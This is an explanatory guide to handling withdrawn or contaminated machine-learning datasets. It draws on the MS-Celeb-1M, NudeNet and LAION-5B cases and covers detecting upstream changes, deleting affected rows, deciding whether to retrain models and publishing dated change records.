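Withdrawing a dataset does not always stop people from using it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) tracked two datasets that their creators withdrew in April 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, video of people on Duke University's campus. In a 20% sample of the papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives, it found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020 alone, which suggests about 270 and 365 uses across all the citing papers. Most of these uses were through derived datasets.

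After Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, two download sites still hosted the dataset and 20 GitHub repositories still offered face recognition models trained on it. The dataset's old web page held only filler text, and Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over", so even a careful user could have missed the privacy complaints behind the withdrawal. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) covers six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut back. Only the creators of Tiny Images had publicly asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies.

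Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four GitHub projects still using it in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. But its search used Google to look for the dataset's name, and could easily have missed projects that don't mention it.

In a more recent case, illegal images went unnoticed for years in a dataset that researchers reuse. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software that detects nudity, had been on Academic Torrents since June 2019. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that it contained nearly 680 images that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material involving minors. More than 120 showed known victims. The centre sent a removal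 notice, and the images are no longer available from that site.

The centre also found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. The teams that used the classifier had never downloaded an image and had little reason to follow news about the dataset.

### Reports that nobody could act on

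Amazon found suspected child sexual abuse images in its training data throughout 2025 and removed them before training. It reported hundreds of thousands of items to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children but could not say where they came from, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in The Star. An official at the center called the reports "inactionable". Without a source, the center can't help police find a victim or ask a website to take an image down.

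The total overstates the number of abuse images because Amazon deliberately set its detection software to flag too much. Amazon said the software compared the files with known images of real victims, and that none of its reports concerned AI-generated pictures. There were about 380,000 reports in the first half of the year, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

Amazon said it had obtained the data from external sources and did not have the details. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon had told the center this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel. Other companies reported far fewer images but included details that the center could pass to police.

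A developer who downloads images from a URL table can avoid Amazon's position by recording each image's URL, the name of its parent dataset and the download date with the file.

### From a notice to a clean dataset

The team first has to find out about the change. Somebody should check each parent dataset's page, commit history and discussion threads, as well as the curators' website, on a fixed date every few months and again before every training run. The discussion threads can give early warning, since the complaint about LAION-5B's caption came 16 months before the withdrawal. News searches help too, because some creators withdraw a dataset without giving the reason.

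The team can use the list of parent datasets it drew up when tracing licences to decide which pages to watch. The list should give each version and include any pre-trained model the team started from, as the NudeNet classifier shows. It should also include closely related datasets. Hong and colleagues point out that, according to CommonPool's curators, CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. A notice about LAION-5B therefore concerns CommonPool users, even though CommonPool's only listed parent is Common Crawl.

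Suppose a team drew 10 million rows at random from LAION-5B in 2022 and finds the set on an old server in December 2026. Because every row came from LAION-5B, the team can compare the set with Re-LAION-5B, keep the rows whose addresses appear in both, and delete the rest. Going by LAION's published figure for the stricter version, it would lose about 300,000 rows, or 3%. On average, about four of those would be among the 2,236 suspected links. The team would delete all 300,000 because nobody can safely tell it which four they are.

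The same method would also delete every row of a mixed dataset that didn't come from LAION. A team with such a dataset needs a column recording each row's source, so that it can test only the LAION rows. CommonPool has no such column. Its users would need the old LAION-5B table to work out which links LAION had removed, and responsible holders have deleted that table. Users can instead ask a child protection organisation about having their images scanned.

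The team then has to delete the rows, the images, and any resized copies, backups and files computed from the images. Wang and Groth note that deletions often fail to reach caches, derived features and old training sets. Scanning the stored files for exact hashes would miss most resized copies, so matching by address is better. Nobody should open the files to check. If software flags an image as abuse material, the team should take advice from a lawyer or the national hotline before doing anything else, since it may have a legal duty to report the image.

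### Why a trained model is harder to correct

Deleting a row from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. During training, every batch of images slightly changes the same millions or billions of parameters, so no particular parameters correspond to a single photograph.

Retraining a model from the start without an image is the sure way to remove that image's influence, but it may cost as much as the original training. Developers can also try machine unlearning, a group of techniques that adjust a finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Luccioni and colleagues cite research showing that details removed from a dataset can sometimes be recovered even after a developer retrains a model on the edited version.

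A corrected model doesn't replace the copies people already have. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) points out that LAION's update came after developers had trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on data that included some illegal images. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on version 1.5, and recommended that platforms stop distributing those without safeguards. An official at the Canadian centre told O'Brien and Hadero "We can't take that back," referring to an older version that many people had on their own computers.

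US regulators, like European ones, can order a company to delete a model. Ever, a photo storage company, misled customers about its use of their pictures. The Federal Trade Commission required it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from those pictures, as well as the photographs of users who had closed their accounts.

Whether to retrain depends mainly on why the upstream data changed.

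| Upstream change | What to do with the data | What to do with a model already trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| The curators fixed a technical fault, such as duplicate pages | Use the new version for the next run | Usually keep it, and state which version it used |
| The curators removed websites after a legal notice | Remove the same pages | Take legal advice, and leave the pages out of the next run |
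| Someone found illegal images | Stop using the data and delete all copies, following advice on reporting | Stop distributing the model until the team has assessed it, and retrain on clean data if it can produce sexual images |
| The dataset disappeared without explanation | Pause, ask the curators and search for audits | Delay new releases until the reason is known |

For illegal images, the decision shouldn't rest only on whether they changed what the model can do. The Stanford report concluded that the images probably had some influence but not necessarily a drastic one, since a model can combine what it learns from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. It also raised the concern that repeated copies of the same image could reinforce a particular victim's likeness.

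### Publishing the change

The team should add a dated entry to its record and leave the old answers visible, because readers with an earlier copy need to know what that copy contains. For the 10 million rows from LAION-5B, the entry could read: "On 4 December 2026 we compared this dataset with Re-LAION-5B research-safe and deleted 304,000 rows that were not in it, along with their images and backups. We trained version 1 of our model on the old data in 2023. We have stopped distributing that version but cannot recall existing copies. If you downloaded this dataset before 4 December, delete your copy and use the new one."

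The entry should not include the deleted addresses. If the team has published its dataset in a repository that keeps old versions, anyone can still retrieve the old table by its commit hash. The team should ask the platform to take down the old versions, and keep the commit hash in its own record so that other people can tell whether they have the affected copy.

The team should also write to anyone it knows has built on the data. In an invented example from Luccioni and colleagues, a laboratory withdraws a dataset of faces and can email everyone who downloaded it, because it had asked for their university email addresses. It also asks the administrators of a second site that holds a copy to replace the files with a dated notice that links to the full explanation.
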